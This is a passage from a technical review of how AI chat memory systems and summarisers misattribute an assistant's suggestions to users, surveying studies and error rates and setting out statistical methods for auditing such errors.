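| "The user wants to become a teacher." | Changed meaning | A question has become a statement, and a stronger one. |
| "Teaching is a good option for the user." | Viewpoint distortion | The assistant's opinion appears as a fact. |
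| "The user asked how long the training takes because they want to teach." | Extrinsic context | The summarizer has added a reason. |

The third sentence is almost identical to the teacher record. Ramnath and colleagues define changed meaning to include exaggeration and questions rewritten as statements, so that category fits the record better than speaker misattribution does. But it also includes errors that have nothing to do with speakers, such as a recipe with tofu instead of mushrooms. The rate for changed meaning would therefore be too broad a measure, and the rate for speaker misattribution would be too narrow.

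Viewpoint distortion occurred in 20.8% of the summaries, often at the beginning. Users tended to start by explaining why they were asking, and the summary repeated the explanation as a fact. By the strict definition, almost every memory record has this fault. For example, "User is vegetarian" states as fact something the user said and nobody checked. Ramnath and colleagues accept this wording when little is at stake, but not for a conversation between a bank and a client, for example. The strict definition would be of little use to an auditor of chat memory because it would flag good and bad records alike. A narrower version would flag only records whose content came from the assistant.

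A summary that puts turns in the wrong order can make an idea look like the user's own. In one conversation, a user asks for fun shows to watch, the assistant suggests one on Netflix, and the user then mentions having a different service, Peacock. The summary begins with the user asking for shows on Peacock, which makes the assistant's first suggestion look careless. The same kind of reordering in the teacher transcript would have the user bring up teaching before the assistant does.

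An omission can have the same effect. Ramnath and colleagues found a missed turn in 29.7% of the summaries, usually from the middle of the conversation. If the missing turn is the one where the assistant suggested teaching, the summary might read "The user is tired of their job and asked how long teacher training takes." Both statements are true, but a later reader would probably conclude that teaching was the user's idea.

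### How well models detect speaker errors

Checking summaries by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. In *Annotating and Detecting Fine-grained Factual Errors for Dialogue Summarization*, Zhu, Qi and Lau tested two detectors, which averaged an F1 score of about 0.25 across six classes of error. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of errors found, and a perfect score is 1. Ferracane and colleagues had more success by prompting ChatGPT separately for each type of error and then asking it to verify its findings. On summaries by the newer models, this method reached a balanced accuracy of 70% at deciding whether a summary contained any error, while four older automatic measures scored between 40% and 50%.

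Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{faulty summaries flagged}}{\text{all faulty summaries}} + \frac{\text{sound summaries passed}}{\text{all sound summaries}}\right)$$

A judge that guesses gets 50%. So does a judge that passes everything, which would look excellent on ordinary accuracy if errors are rare.

Ramnath and colleagues gave four models a definition and examples of each error type and asked them to check every sentence. The researchers ran each check five times and combined the answers. The table shows balanced accuracy per summary, in percent, for four of the error types.

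| Error type | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker misattribution | 70.8 | 72.9 | 69.7 | 58.7 |
| Wrong turn sequence | 78.4 | 73.4 | 72.7 | 54.4 |
| Changed meaning | 55.0 | 51.6 | 51.9 | 47.8 |
| Viewpoint distortion | 78.0 | 56.8 | 52.0 | 57.4 |

Three of the four judges were clearly better than guessing at speaker misattribution. They were slightly worse at finding the exact sentence, scoring from 55.9% to 69.9%. No judge did much better than chance on changed meaning, which is more worrying for anyone auditing a memory because the teacher record most likely belongs in that category. Ramnath and colleagues suspect this is partly because the annotators were strict about changed meaning. A judge that treats "asked about" and "is interested in" as equivalent would fail by the annotators' standard, but it would also miss the errors that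 matter most in a memory.

A balanced accuracy of 73% is too low to trust any single flag. If 100 out of 1,000 summaries are faulty, a judge that correctly classifies 73% of both the faulty and the sound ones will flag 73 faulty summaries and 243 sound ones, so more than three quarters of its flags will be false alarms. An auditor who has measured the judge's error rates can use them to correct the estimated share of faulty summaries, but still won't know which flags are right.

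These scores probably understate what a good judge can do today. The four models date from 2025 or earlier, and Ramnath and colleagues did little to refine the prompts.

### Meetings and medical visits

Studies of meeting summaries often put speaker errors in a broader category. *What's Wrong?* (2024) presents QMSum Mistake, a dataset of 200 summaries of business, academic and parliamentary meetings. Annotators labelled nine types of error with good agreement. *Is my Meeting Summary Good?* (2024) uses the dataset with eight types. One of these, "coreference", covers misattributed statements, unresolved references to people or things, and missing mentions, so counting coreference errors would not tell us how many were speaker errors. The dataset also can't be used to estimate how common errors are in general, because the researchers included its 31 error-free summaries as controls, to test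 whether a detector reports errors where there are none. The other 169 summaries contain errors.

In medicine, AI scribes listen to a visit and draft the clinical note. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a 2026 review, describes an error very similar to the one in the teacher record, in which the scribe records a clinician's question as something the patient reported. For example, "Any chest pain?" might become "Patient reports chest pain". A clinician may not notice the error because the note can still read naturally.

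Clinicians find speaker errors when they edit AI-drafted notes. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026), they reported finding symptoms that someone other than the patient had described, and a spouse's transplant recorded as the patient's. In another case, a nurse came into the room to discuss someone else's chemotherapy, and the draft included that discussion.

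Some of these errors occur because a scribe has to work out from the audio who is speaking. *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* therefore counts wrong speakers separately from wrong words. A typed chat doesn't have this problem, because the software records who sent each message. Error rates for scribes may thus overstate how often a chat memory confuses speakers, at least where the errors come from speech recognition.

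Correct labels don't prevent the error, though. *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* examines typed notes that a language model rewrote in plainer language. In one note, a psychiatrist wrote that a patient, referred to only as "her", found it hard to set boundaries with their mother. The rewritten version attributed this difficulty to the patient's father. There was no audio and only one author, but the model still had to resolve who "her" was.

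*Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* (2026) comes closest to measuring how often a model attributes outside material to a person. It used Llama 3.3 70B, which also wrote DIAL-SUMMER's summaries, to summarise and score interview transcripts. Experts checked a random 10% of the reports and found 93.3% fully accurate, but 2.7% contained invented statements that affected the scores. Most of these statements described symptoms as distressing or disruptive to daily life, which the people interviewed had not reported. The wording came from the model's scoring guidance. An assistant's suggestion is also text in the model's input that the person didn't write, so the same kind of error seems possible in a memory. The rate may not be the same, since guidance and suggestions differ in many ways.

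In *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* (2026), a physician gave 6 of 68 AI-drafted orthopaedic notes a low score. In five of these, the system had "misattributed" background words or fragments of conversation, meaning that it put them in the wrong parts of the note, not necessarily that it confused two speakers.

Other evaluations have no separate category for misattribution. The physicians in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* checked drafts for accidental inclusions, omissions, hallucinations and bias. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* counts hallucinations and factual inaccuracies, among other things. A doctor's guess recorded as the patient's own belief could fit several of these categories.

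### Length, age and direction

The chats in these datasets are short compared with what an assistant's memory has to process. DIAL-SUMMER's conversations have between 4 and 20 turns and come from a 2022 source. A current assistant can make ten suggestions in one reply, and a user may come back to one of them weeks later. Chen and Yang's summaries matched the human ones less well as the number of turns and participants rose, so longer histories could produce more errors. But BART, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 are older than the models in use in late 2026, which may identify speakers more accurately. The published rates don't show which effect is larger.

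The direction of the error matters more for memory than either of these. Crediting the user's opinion to the assistant may make the memory lose something true about the user, while crediting the assistant's idea to the user adds something false. A combined error rate counts both equally, so a system could halve it by fixing only the first kind. DIAL-SUMMER's annotators marked the sentence containing each error and wrote a reason for it, so someone with the dataset could sort its speaker errors by direction without annotating the conversations again.

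## How often memory systems store the assistant's words as facts about the user

Few published figures on memory errors measure misattribution itself. Most measure something close to it, such as how many false statements a memory stores or how many of its records the user's messages don't support. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures misattribution in one simple case, using test dialogues in which an assistant makes a suggestion and the user ignores it. Extractors recorded the suggestion as the user's own choice in 13% of the tests.

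Those dialogues came from customer service, though, and the researchers didn't test finished memory products. Other studies tested products or examined the memories ChatGPT had stored about real users, but they counted somewhat different errors.

### Suggestions that the user ignored

Zhan and colleagues took 50 customer-service dialogues about flights, shopping and phone service and added a short exchange to each, in two versions. In the first, the assistant proposes a lasting choice that is up to the user, such as a profile setting, and the user neither accepts nor repeats it. In the second, the user states the same choice themselves. The rest of the dialogue stays the same, so any difference in the records should come from who stated the choice.

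Seven language models then acted as extractors, each with the same seven prompts. The researchers adapted five prompts from memory systems such as Mem0, LangMem and Letta, and wrote the other two. This gave 2,450 tests of each version (50 × 7 × 7). Another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, judged the records.

| Outcome | Assistant proposed it, user ignored it | User stated it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored as the user's choice | 318 (13.0%) | 2,329 (95.1%) |
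| Stored with its source | 353 (14.4%) | – |
| Not stored | 1,779 (72.6%) | 121 (4.9%) |

The extractors correctly treated the two speakers differently. But when they stored one of the assistant's proposals, they omitted its source 47% of the time.

The 13% rate is per suggestion, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.1% to 19.9%. The interval is wide because all the tests share the same 50 dialogues. If the rate held for a personal assistant, a user who ignored 100 such suggestions would have about 13 of them stored in memory as their own choices. The study gives no per-record rate because the judge looked only for the inserted choice and didn't check the other records.

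The 13% figure is the appropriate one for assistant suggestions, because Zhan and colleagues' headline figure of 17.8% pools seven situations, and most of the others involve claims from tools or third parties. For example, when a tool's output contained a third party's report about the user, the extractors stored it as a plain fact about the user in 39.1% of tests.

The pooled rate varied widely by extractor, from 5.2% for GPT-5.5 to 30.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by prompt, from 7.6% to 24.0%. A low rate can be misleading. GPT-5.5 made no errors with one of the Mem0 prompts, but only because it stored none of the 350 claims the user hadn't backed.

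The researchers marked the passage containing the claim and told the extractors to store it, to see how they would attribute claims they had been omitting. With an otherwise identical prompt, the pooled error rate rose from 21.6% to 55.8%. The rise was smaller for assistant suggestions alone, with a confidence interval of 8.9 to 21.1 percentage points. Tuning an extractor to store more could therefore also make it misattribute more.

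The judging seems reliable. Two other models reviewed a large sample of difficult and ordinary cases, and a majority vote among the three judges would have changed only 0.6% of all outcomes. It is less clear whether the result applies to chat memory, because the extractors used adapted prompts and a shared output format, without the updating and merging that a product would add. One of the prompts also included an instruction not to add information about sources, which may have raised the rate.

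The biggest gap in this test is that it only covers suggestions the user *ignored*. The user in the teacher transcript *explored* the assistant's suggestion by asking how long the training takes. A question like that makes the topic look relevant to the user, so explored suggestions probably produce more misattributions than ignored ones.

 

### False statements that memory products kept

*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested actual memory products on much longer conversations. The researchers invented 20 users, each with a profile, a career and tastes that change over the years, and had language models write each user's conversations with an assistant. These conversations total about 160,000 tokens per user in the medium set. For the long set, the researchers inserted unrelated general-knowledge and maths questions to bring the total to about a million tokens per user.

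The assistant's turns also contain 2,648 planted false statements about the users. The assistant mentions each one in passing, as if it were true, and the user doesn't confirm it. In one example of a memory error, the assistant says that the user's friends Linda and Mark supported them. The user thanks the assistant and talks about Linda and Joseph. A memory that lists Mark as a supportive friend has taken this from the assistant.

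Chen and colleagues call their measure False Memory Resistance:

$$\text{False Memory Resistance} = \frac{\text{planted statements the memory ignored}}{\text{all planted statements}}$$

The table shows it next to recall, the share of true facts about the user that the memory stored correctly. All figures are percentages.

| Product | Resistance, medium set | Recall, medium set | Resistance, long set | Recall, long set |
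|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 56.8 | 42.9 | 87.7 | 3.2 |
| Mem0-Graph | 55.7 | 43.3 | 88.4 | 2.2 |
| Memobase | 80.8 | 14.6 | 85.4 | 6.2 |
| MemOS | 44.9 | 74.1 | 28.9 | 81.9 |
| Supermemory | 51.8 | 41.5 | 36.9 | 53.0 |

The share of planted statements that a product stored is 100% minus its resistance. On the medium set, this share ranged from 19% for Memobase to 55% for MemOS. On the long set, MemOS stored 71%.

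An empty memory would score 100% on resistance because it would contain no false statements, but it would contain no true ones either. Mem0 appeared to improve on the long set because it stored less of everything, including planted statements. It wrote only 2,433 records on that set, compared with 16,291 on the medium set.

A fairer test is whether a product stores true facts more often than planted ones. On the medium set, Mem0 stored 43% of each. On the long set, it stored 12% of the planted statements and 3% of the true facts. MemOS was the only product that stored a larger share of the true facts than of the planted statements, with 74% against 55% on the medium set and 82% against 71% on the long set. These comparisons are rough, because partly recorded statements may count differently in the two figures.

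Zhan and colleagues' extractors distinguished the user's statements from the assistant's much better than the products tested in HaluMem did. The wording of the planted statements may explain part of the difference. An extractor can copy "Your friend Mark supported you" directly as a fact about the user, but it would have to turn "You could train as a teacher" into a wish first. Users also have a reason to correct a false claim about their lives but no obligation to turn down a suggestion, so their silence after a false claim is stronger evidence that they accept it. HaluMem's figures could therefore overstate how often these products store suggestions as the user's views.

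The formula also has no separate category for records that keep the source, such as "The assistant said that Mark supported the user." Zhan and colleagues would count such a record as correct.

HaluMem's data also allow a rough estimate of the rate per record. If each planted statement that a system stored produced exactly one record, these statements would make up about 7% of Mem0's records on the medium set and 2% of MemOS's. MemOS's share is lower, even though it stored more of the planted statements, because it wrote over four times as many records. Neither percentage is a good estimate of the rate in real use, because the researchers chose how many false statements to plant, about one for every 11 rounds of dialogue.

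Another of their measures, memory accuracy, would be a poor choice for auditing misattribution. It scores how well the conversation supports each stored record, and no product reached 62%. The judge, GPT-4o, is allowed to count support from anywhere in the dialogue, including the assistant's turns. A record that Mark supported the user could count as accurate because the assistant had said so.

Human reviewers checked more than half of the sessions in the medium set and found 95.7% of the sampled reference facts and questions correct. Their review did not cover GPT-4o's scoring of the products. The tested versions date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. Several of the researchers also helped develop MemOS, although its resistance scores were the lowest in the test.

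### What ChatGPT saved about real users

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,050 memories from the ChatGPT accounts of 65 people. They were among 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had requested their data under European privacy law and donated it for research. At the time, ChatGPT saved a memory by calling an internal tool during the conversation, so the researchers could trace each memory to the user message before it.

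ChatGPT had created 96% of the memories without being asked. The researchers searched the user messages for words such as "remember" and "save", so they would have missed requests phrased differently, but the share is probably still very high. About 52% of the memories had psychological content, and 73% of those (about 38% of all the memories) recorded desires, a category that includes preferences, wishes and goals. Misattribution could do the most damage in this group, which would include a memory such as "User wants to become a teacher".

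GPT-4o then rated how well the user's side of the conversations supported each memory. Against the fullest comparison text, the results were:

| Rating | Share of memories |
|---|---|
| Directly stated or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

Two of the researchers rated 50 memories and agreed with GPT-4o about 94% of the time. Dash and colleagues conclude that the memories mostly represent the conversations faithfully. This seems right for the facts users stated about themselves.

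The 9% in the last two rows combines possible misattributions with other problems and isn't a misattribution rate. The comparison text contained the user's messages and earlier memories but none of ChatGPT's replies, so GPT-4o could tell that the user hadn't said something but not whether ChatGPT had. Some memories got low ratings because they drew on a file the user had uploaded, which GPT-4o didn't see. Another, "User likes Nirvana", was a plausible inference from the user's request for similar bands.

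Misattributed records could also have received good ratings. The next table lists the ratings the teacher record might get, depending on what the comparison text contains. These ratings are guesses based on the published scale.

| Comparison text | Plausible rating | Is the record correct? |
|---|---|---|
| "Interesting, how long does that take?" | Unsupported | No |
| "What do teachers earn?" | Logically inferred | No |
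| An earlier memory, "User is considering a career in teaching", based only on the assistant's suggestion | Paraphrased | No |
| "Yes, the second one, that's what I want to do", where the second option was teaching | Weakly supported | Yes |

The third row is the most worrying, because a wrong memory can make a later one look well supported. In the last row, a correct record can look doubtful if the user adopted a suggestion without repeating it. The true rate of misattribution could therefore be higher or lower than 9%.

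Dash and colleagues also report that 84% of the memories are directly grounded in what users wrote. They measured this by word overlap, the share of a memory's words that also appear in the comparison text. The overlap was 47% when they used only the latest message and 84% when they used the full history. Some of that rise is expected because words like "wants" and "job" will appear somewhere in a long history whether or not the memory is correct.

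OpenAI doesn't say whether ChatGPT's memory draws on the assistant's side of a conversation, but a few of the published examples suggest that ChatGPT's own words did enter it. One user asked ChatGPT to change someone's occupation to something more interesting, and ruled out travel writer and photographer. ChatGPT's memory recorded that the occupation "has been changed to a creative director for a sustainable fashion brand". The user's message doesn't mention fashion, so ChatGPT probably supplied the new job. The person may be a fictional character, and the user did ask for an idea, so this isn't clearly a misattribution.

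Another memory describes a user who was unfamiliar with Gantt charts but has since learned that project managers use them. That explanation most likely came from ChatGPT as well. The user may have learned this, but asking about Gantt charts wouldn't show that they did.

### Records that the conversation doesn't support

The result can change considerably depending on how much of the history a judge sees. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) checked 400 records that language models had written from two sets of long conversations, one of them HaluMem's medium set. They first compared each record with the passages the model had cited. When they added up to 12 more passages from the earlier history, nearly 60% of the records that had looked unsupported turned out to have support. Between 17% and 21% of all records remained unsupported.

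The 17% to 21% is a per-record rate for every kind of unsupported content. It includes, for instance, a record that says someone moved to Boston because of a new job when the history mentions the move and the job but doesn't connect them. Liu and Zhao's labels show whether the history supports a record, not who said what, so misattributions may account for only a small part of the rate. The rate could also leave out some misattributions, if a judge accepted the assistant's suggestion as support.

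For *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) had a model extract users' preferences from two large collections of real chats and quote the user messages that supported each one. A model from a different family then rejected any preference that contradicted the dialogue or went further than the user had. Tan and colleagues used this check to clean their data for a study of how memory affects the variety of answers, not to estimate an error rate. They considered it necessary even though every preference already came with a quotation from the user.

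### Guesses about the user

The highest figures in this field come from a study of over-inference, where a model makes claims about a user that go beyond the evidence. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave twelve models three facts about each of 150 invented people. The models then did six tasks for each person, such as choosing a birthday present, writing a letter of recommendation and describing their home. Claude Opus 4.7 sorted the resulting 143,616 claims into four classes:

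- *grounded*: restates one of the facts
- *reasonable*: goes one common-sense step further
- *stereotype*: relies on the person's job or social group
- *fabricated*: has no basis in the facts

The last two count as over-inference. They made up between 35% and 49% of each model's claims, averaging 41.6%. A human annotator checked 400 claims and agreed with Claude 95% of the time on whether they were over-inference.

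None of this is misattribution, because the models were given only facts about the person and no assistant suggestions that could be mistaken for the person's views. A model's statement that a software engineer lives in a minimalist flat is a guess about the user, and its cause and remedy may both differ from those of a misattributed record.

The tasks also encouraged invention. Over-inference was most common in descriptions of the person's home, at 58%, because the models couldn't write one from three facts about work and hobbies without making up details. For birthday presents it was 27%. When the researchers asked the models only to list what they could infer and link it to evidence, just 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences were wrong. Extracting memories is probably more like making such a list than describing a home, so the 41.6% would be a poor estimate of the share of unsupported records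 in a memory.

Sun and colleagues ran a small memory test in which each model kept an updated profile over eight rounds of conversation with two invented users. By the end, GPT-5.5's profiles contained an average of 125 inferred attributes. The prompt included an instruction to keep earlier attributes, which explains some of the growth, but the models also failed to correct inferences when the user contradicted them. For example, GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" after a user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

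A model's count of its own unsupported claims is a poor basis for comparing it with other models. Qwen3-8B classed 13% of its claims as over-inference, but Claude classed 49% of them that way, the highest share for any of the twelve models. Models that flagged fewer such claims tended to make more of them, although this pattern is uncertain with only twelve models. A model's audit was more useful for finding which of its own answers had the most problems.

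Over-inference can still lead to misattribution if the assistant's guess appears in a reply. In the study, letters of recommendation praised people for things the three facts didn't mention, such as mentoring junior colleagues. Suppose a user asks for such a letter, says "Great, thanks" and closes the chat. The user has accepted the letter but hasn't said that the claim is true. If an extractor then records "User has mentored junior colleagues" from the letter, it stores the assistant's guess as a fact about the user.

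## How to audit a memory system for this error

To look for misattribution, an auditor can sample records about real users and trace each to the conversation it came from, or run scripted conversations in which the assistant makes known suggestions and then read what the memory stored. Sampling real records shows how much of an actual memory is wrong, but it covers only what users happened to discuss. Scripted conversations can cover every kind of reply but may not resemble real use, so it's worth doing both.

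### How the two rates relate

Suppose users leave 1,000 suggestions unadopted and the extractor stores 5% of them as the users' own views, with one record for each. That makes 50 wrong records. If the memory holds 400 records in all, 12.5% of it is wrong, or one record in eight. The same 50 mistakes give a per-suggestion rate of 5% and a per-record rate of 12.5%. In general,

$$\text{per-record rate} = \text{per-suggestion rate} \times \frac{k \times \text{unadopted suggestions}}{\text{all stored records}}$$

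where $k$ is the average number of records that each wrongly stored suggestion produces.

If the extractor picked up 1,600 more true facts, the memory would hold 2,000 records and the per-record rate would fall to 2.5%, even though the extractor would be no better at telling the speakers apart. The per-suggestion rate is therefore the right one for comparing extractors, while the per-record rate shows how far to trust a random record.

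To measure the per-suggestion error rate in real use, the auditor has to sample conversations, list every suggestion in them, label whether the user adopted each one, and look for the unadopted ones in the memory. A sample of memory records isn't enough, because a suggestion that the extractor rightly left out has no record.

An audit should find plenty of suggestions. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) analysed ChatGPT histories donated by 300 people and found that users followed a suggestion from ChatGPT in 18.3% of turns and didn't follow one in 24.6%. But these figures cover follow-up questions and offers at the end of a reply, such as an offer to draft an email, and many of those would never lead to a record about the user. A user who accepts such an offer usually does so only for the task, so it still counts as unadopted. A pilot with a few dozen conversations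 will give a better idea of how many to read.

### Tracing real records

1. Export the records and the complete transcripts on the same day, since the system may rewrite a record at any time.
2. Split profiles and merged records into single claims. "User enjoys coaching and wants to become a teacher" is two claims, and only one may be wrong.
3. Draw a random sample of claims from many users.
4. Find where each idea first came up, and read both speakers' turns from there to the moment the system wrote the record.
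5. Label origin and uptake, and only then compare them with the record's wording.
6. Mark the claim as correct, misattributed, wrong in some other way, or untraceable.

Finding the source is easier if the system links each record to the message before it, as in the ChatGPT data that Dash and colleagues used. The idea may have come up before that message, so the auditor also has to check earlier turns. Without such a link, the auditor has to search everything said before the record was created, including for synonyms of the record's wording.

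Some claims will remain untraceable. Suppose 40 of 400 claims are untraceable and 36 of the other 360 (10%) are misattributed. The rate across all 400 would be 9% if every untraceable claim were correctly attributed, and 19% if every one were misattributed. It's best to report this range along with the 10%.

Closed products don't always let an auditor export everything. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of privacy in commercial AI agents, first inspected the visible memory, if there was one, then asked a general question such as "What do you remember about me?" and finally asked about individual attributes. The last step is risky in an audit for misattribution because a question such as "Do I want to become a teacher?" may lead the assistant to agree, or even to write a new record. The auditor should ask such questions last and include some about ideas that never came up in any conversation.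 A "yes" doesn't prove that a record exists, because the assistant may have searched the old chats.

### Consent and privacy

Reading transcripts exposes much more personal information than reading memory records does, including information about people who never agreed to share it. In Karnam and colleagues' data, 12.8% of the turns contained information about the user's family or friends.

Their handling of participants' data is a good model for an audit. Participants learned about the risks and gave explicit consent before donating their data. The researchers didn't collect the file with names and contact details, kept the rest on secure servers, and committed to deleting it within three years of finishing the project. They labelled the chats with GPT-4o, so the chats didn't go to another AI company, and used an OpenAI workspace that excludes the data from training.

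Annotators usually need only the turns about the sampled idea, not the user's whole history. Someone else can replace names and places before annotation starts, but the speaker labels and the exact wording of the replies have to stay because they are the evidence. After the audit, the team can delete the excerpts and keep only the annotators' labels.

People who agree to donate their chats may use an assistant differently from those who refuse, so auditors should report how many people they asked and how many agreed. Scripted conversations contain no real person's data, so it makes sense to run them first and fix the obvious problems before asking to read anyone's chats.

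### Scripted conversations

The script keeps the suggestion the same and changes what happens around it.

| What changes | Versions | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | 60 ideas, including goals, preferences, beliefs and interpretations | Whether some kinds of suggestion cause more errors |
| User's reply | One for each of the six uptake labels | Which replies the extractor overstates |
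| Who has the idea | A control in which the user proposes it as their own goal | Whether the extractor can store the idea at all |
| Delay | The user replies at once, or in a later session | Whether the extractor writes the record before the user has responded |
| Rewrites | The auditor reads the memory after no further updates, after one and after five | Whether "asked about" turns into "wants" |

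With immediate replies, this makes 60 × 7 = 420 conversations. In 300 of them, the user doesn't adopt the suggestion. The auditor has to run the conversations again to test delayed replies, but not to test rewrites, because the same memory can be read several times. Each conversation needs its own empty memory. Otherwise, a record from the version in which the user adopts teaching could affect the version in which they reject it.

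*MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for memory systems, uses matched versions for the same reason. Its easy texts state a rule in one sentence and its hard texts spread the same rule over three separate sentences, so a difference in scores must come from the spreading. The benchmark's software needs only three functions from a memory system: one that stores a conversation, one that retrieves memories for a question and one that lists everything in the memory.

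An audit requires a function that lists the memories from a given session. Chen and colleagues couldn't score how well one product, Zep, extracted memories because it had no such function. They checked the other products' memory after each session, not only at the end. Checking after each session also helps an auditor see when a wrong record first appears.

The auditor should score missed facts as well as misattributions. An extractor that stores nothing makes no misattributions, but it misses all 120 goals in the conversations where the user adopts the suggestion or has the idea first. Mem0 came close to storing nothing on HaluMem's long conversations. The auditor should report the two scores separately, because an average would hide this failure. Searching for the word "teach" isn't enough to score the test, because a record such as "User does not want to teach" is correct if the user rejected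 the idea.

Testing equal numbers of each type of reply makes the types easy to compare, but real users give some types more often than others. The table uses invented figures both for the results of 300 unadopted suggestions and for how often each type of reply occurs in real transcripts.

| Reply | Stored as the user's view | Rate | Share of unadopted suggestions in real transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
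| Ignored | 2 of 60 | 3% | 60% |
| Acknowledged | 3 of 60 | 5% | 15% |
| Explored | 15 of 60 | 25% | 10% |
| Accepted for this task | 14 of 60 | 23% | 10% |
| Rejected | 2 of 60 | 3% | 5% |

The error rate in the test is 36 out of 300, or 12%. With the real mix of replies, it would be about 8%, because most users in this example ignore the suggestions they don't adopt.

Fixed scripts also can't show how an assistant's own choices in a conversation affect what the memory stores, as *EvalMem* (2026) points out. An assistant that keeps asking "How is your plan to teach going?" may produce more errors than a scripted test would show. In a commercial product, the auditor controls only the user's side anyway. They can ask for a suggestion and give one of the prepared replies, but the suggestion will differ from run to run.

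A second person should check the expected answers before the test. *MemTrace* (2026), a study of how to trace memory errors, found mistakes in the annotations of all three datasets it used, even though people had carefully verified them.

### How precise the result is

The 12% is only an estimate, and a 95% confidence interval shows how far off it might be. The Wilson interval works well for small percentages. With $\hat{p}$ as the observed rate, $n$ as the number of suggestions and $z = 1.96$, its two ends are

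$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p}) + z^2/(4n)}{n}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 36 out of 300, the formula gives a 95% interval of 8.8% to 16.2%. It also gives a sensible interval when an auditor finds no errors, since finding none in 100 records is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7%. *CogniLoad* (2025), a reasoning benchmark, uses the same formula for its error bars, with a smaller $z$ for 90% intervals.

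The formula assumes that each observation is independent of the others, which is rarely true of records from the same person. Someone who politely asks about every suggestion may have ten wrong records for the same reason, and the tenth says little that the first nine didn't. If each user contributes $m$ records, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

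Here $\rho$ is the correlation between records from the same user. If the 300 records come from 30 users with ten each, and $\rho$ is 0.2, the design effect is 2.8. The 300 records then carry about as much information as 107 independent ones, and the interval widens to 7.1% to 19.5%. Adding users narrows the interval much faster than adding records per user.

Scripted tests have the same problem, because the same suggestion appears in several conversations. If Zhan and colleagues' tests of ignored suggestions had been independent, the interval around their 13% would have been about 11.7% to 14.4%, instead of 7.1% to 19.9%. Running each script several times adds more related observations. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for such calculations, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that standard errors can more than triple when the calculation accounts for repeated sampling.

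The auditor can use a bootstrap: draw whole users at random with replacement, recalculate the rate, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. With few users, even this interval may be too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several methods on simulated data with groups of related questions, and only a Bayesian model that included the grouping gave intervals of the right width at every sample size.

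### Reporting annotator agreement

Two people should label at least part of the sample independently. The simplest measure is the share of records on which they agree, but this is misleading if misattributions are rare. Suppose two annotators read 100 records, agree that 92 are sound and 2 are misattributed, and disagree about the other 6. They agree on 94% of all the records, but on only 2 of the 8 that at least one of them flagged.

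Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Both annotators flag 5% of the records, so $P_e$ is 0.905 and kappa is only 0.37. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, is 0.93 for the same labels.

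An audit should report percentage agreement, kappa, AC1 and the counts behind them, so that readers can see how the annotators handled the few records that matter. Kappa alone can be misleading. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), it fell to zero on some tasks because one annotator had given every item the same label, even though the two annotators mostly agreed. Reporting only AC1 isn't a good solution either, since *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cautions that it uses a different model of chance and doesn't simply repair kappa.

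*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, recommends Krippendorff's alpha when not every team member labels every item. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, isn't ideal for the uptake labels because *rejected* doesn't fit on a scale from weak to strong acceptance, and only the boundary between *adopted as a lasting goal* and everything else affects the two rates. It makes sense to report agreement on that boundary separately.

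James also distinguishes reliability from validity. If two annotators both treat "sounds good" as a decision, they will agree with each other but mislabel every such case. Including a few difficult examples, with the reasons for their labels, will help readers judge whether the labels are valid.

### Correcting for an imperfect model judge

A language model can check far more records than people can, but the share it flags isn't the true rate. A judge's sensitivity is the share of misattributed records that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound records that it passes. Its flags therefore include real misattributions and false alarms:

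$$\text{flagged rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true rate})$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for the true rate and credits the result to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

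Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.75, about as good as the best judge of speaker misattribution in DIAL-SUMMER. If this judge flags 30% of the records, the true misattribution rate is 0.05 / 0.45, or about 11%. Out of 1,000 records, 111 would be misattributed. The judge would flag 78 of them, along with 222 of the 889 correctly attributed records.

The result is sensitive to small errors in specificity. If specificity were 0.72 instead of 0.75, the estimate would be 5%, and at 0.78 it would be 17%. If the judge flags fewer than 25% of the records, the formula gives a negative rate, so at least one of the numbers is wrong.

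To estimate sensitivity and specificity, people label a random subset of the records without seeing the judge's verdicts. Sensitivity is the share of records they labeled misattributed that the judge also flagged, and specificity is the share of records they labeled sound that the judge also passed. If the subset consists mainly of flagged records, sensitivity will look too high and specificity too low unless the auditor weights the results to correct for this.

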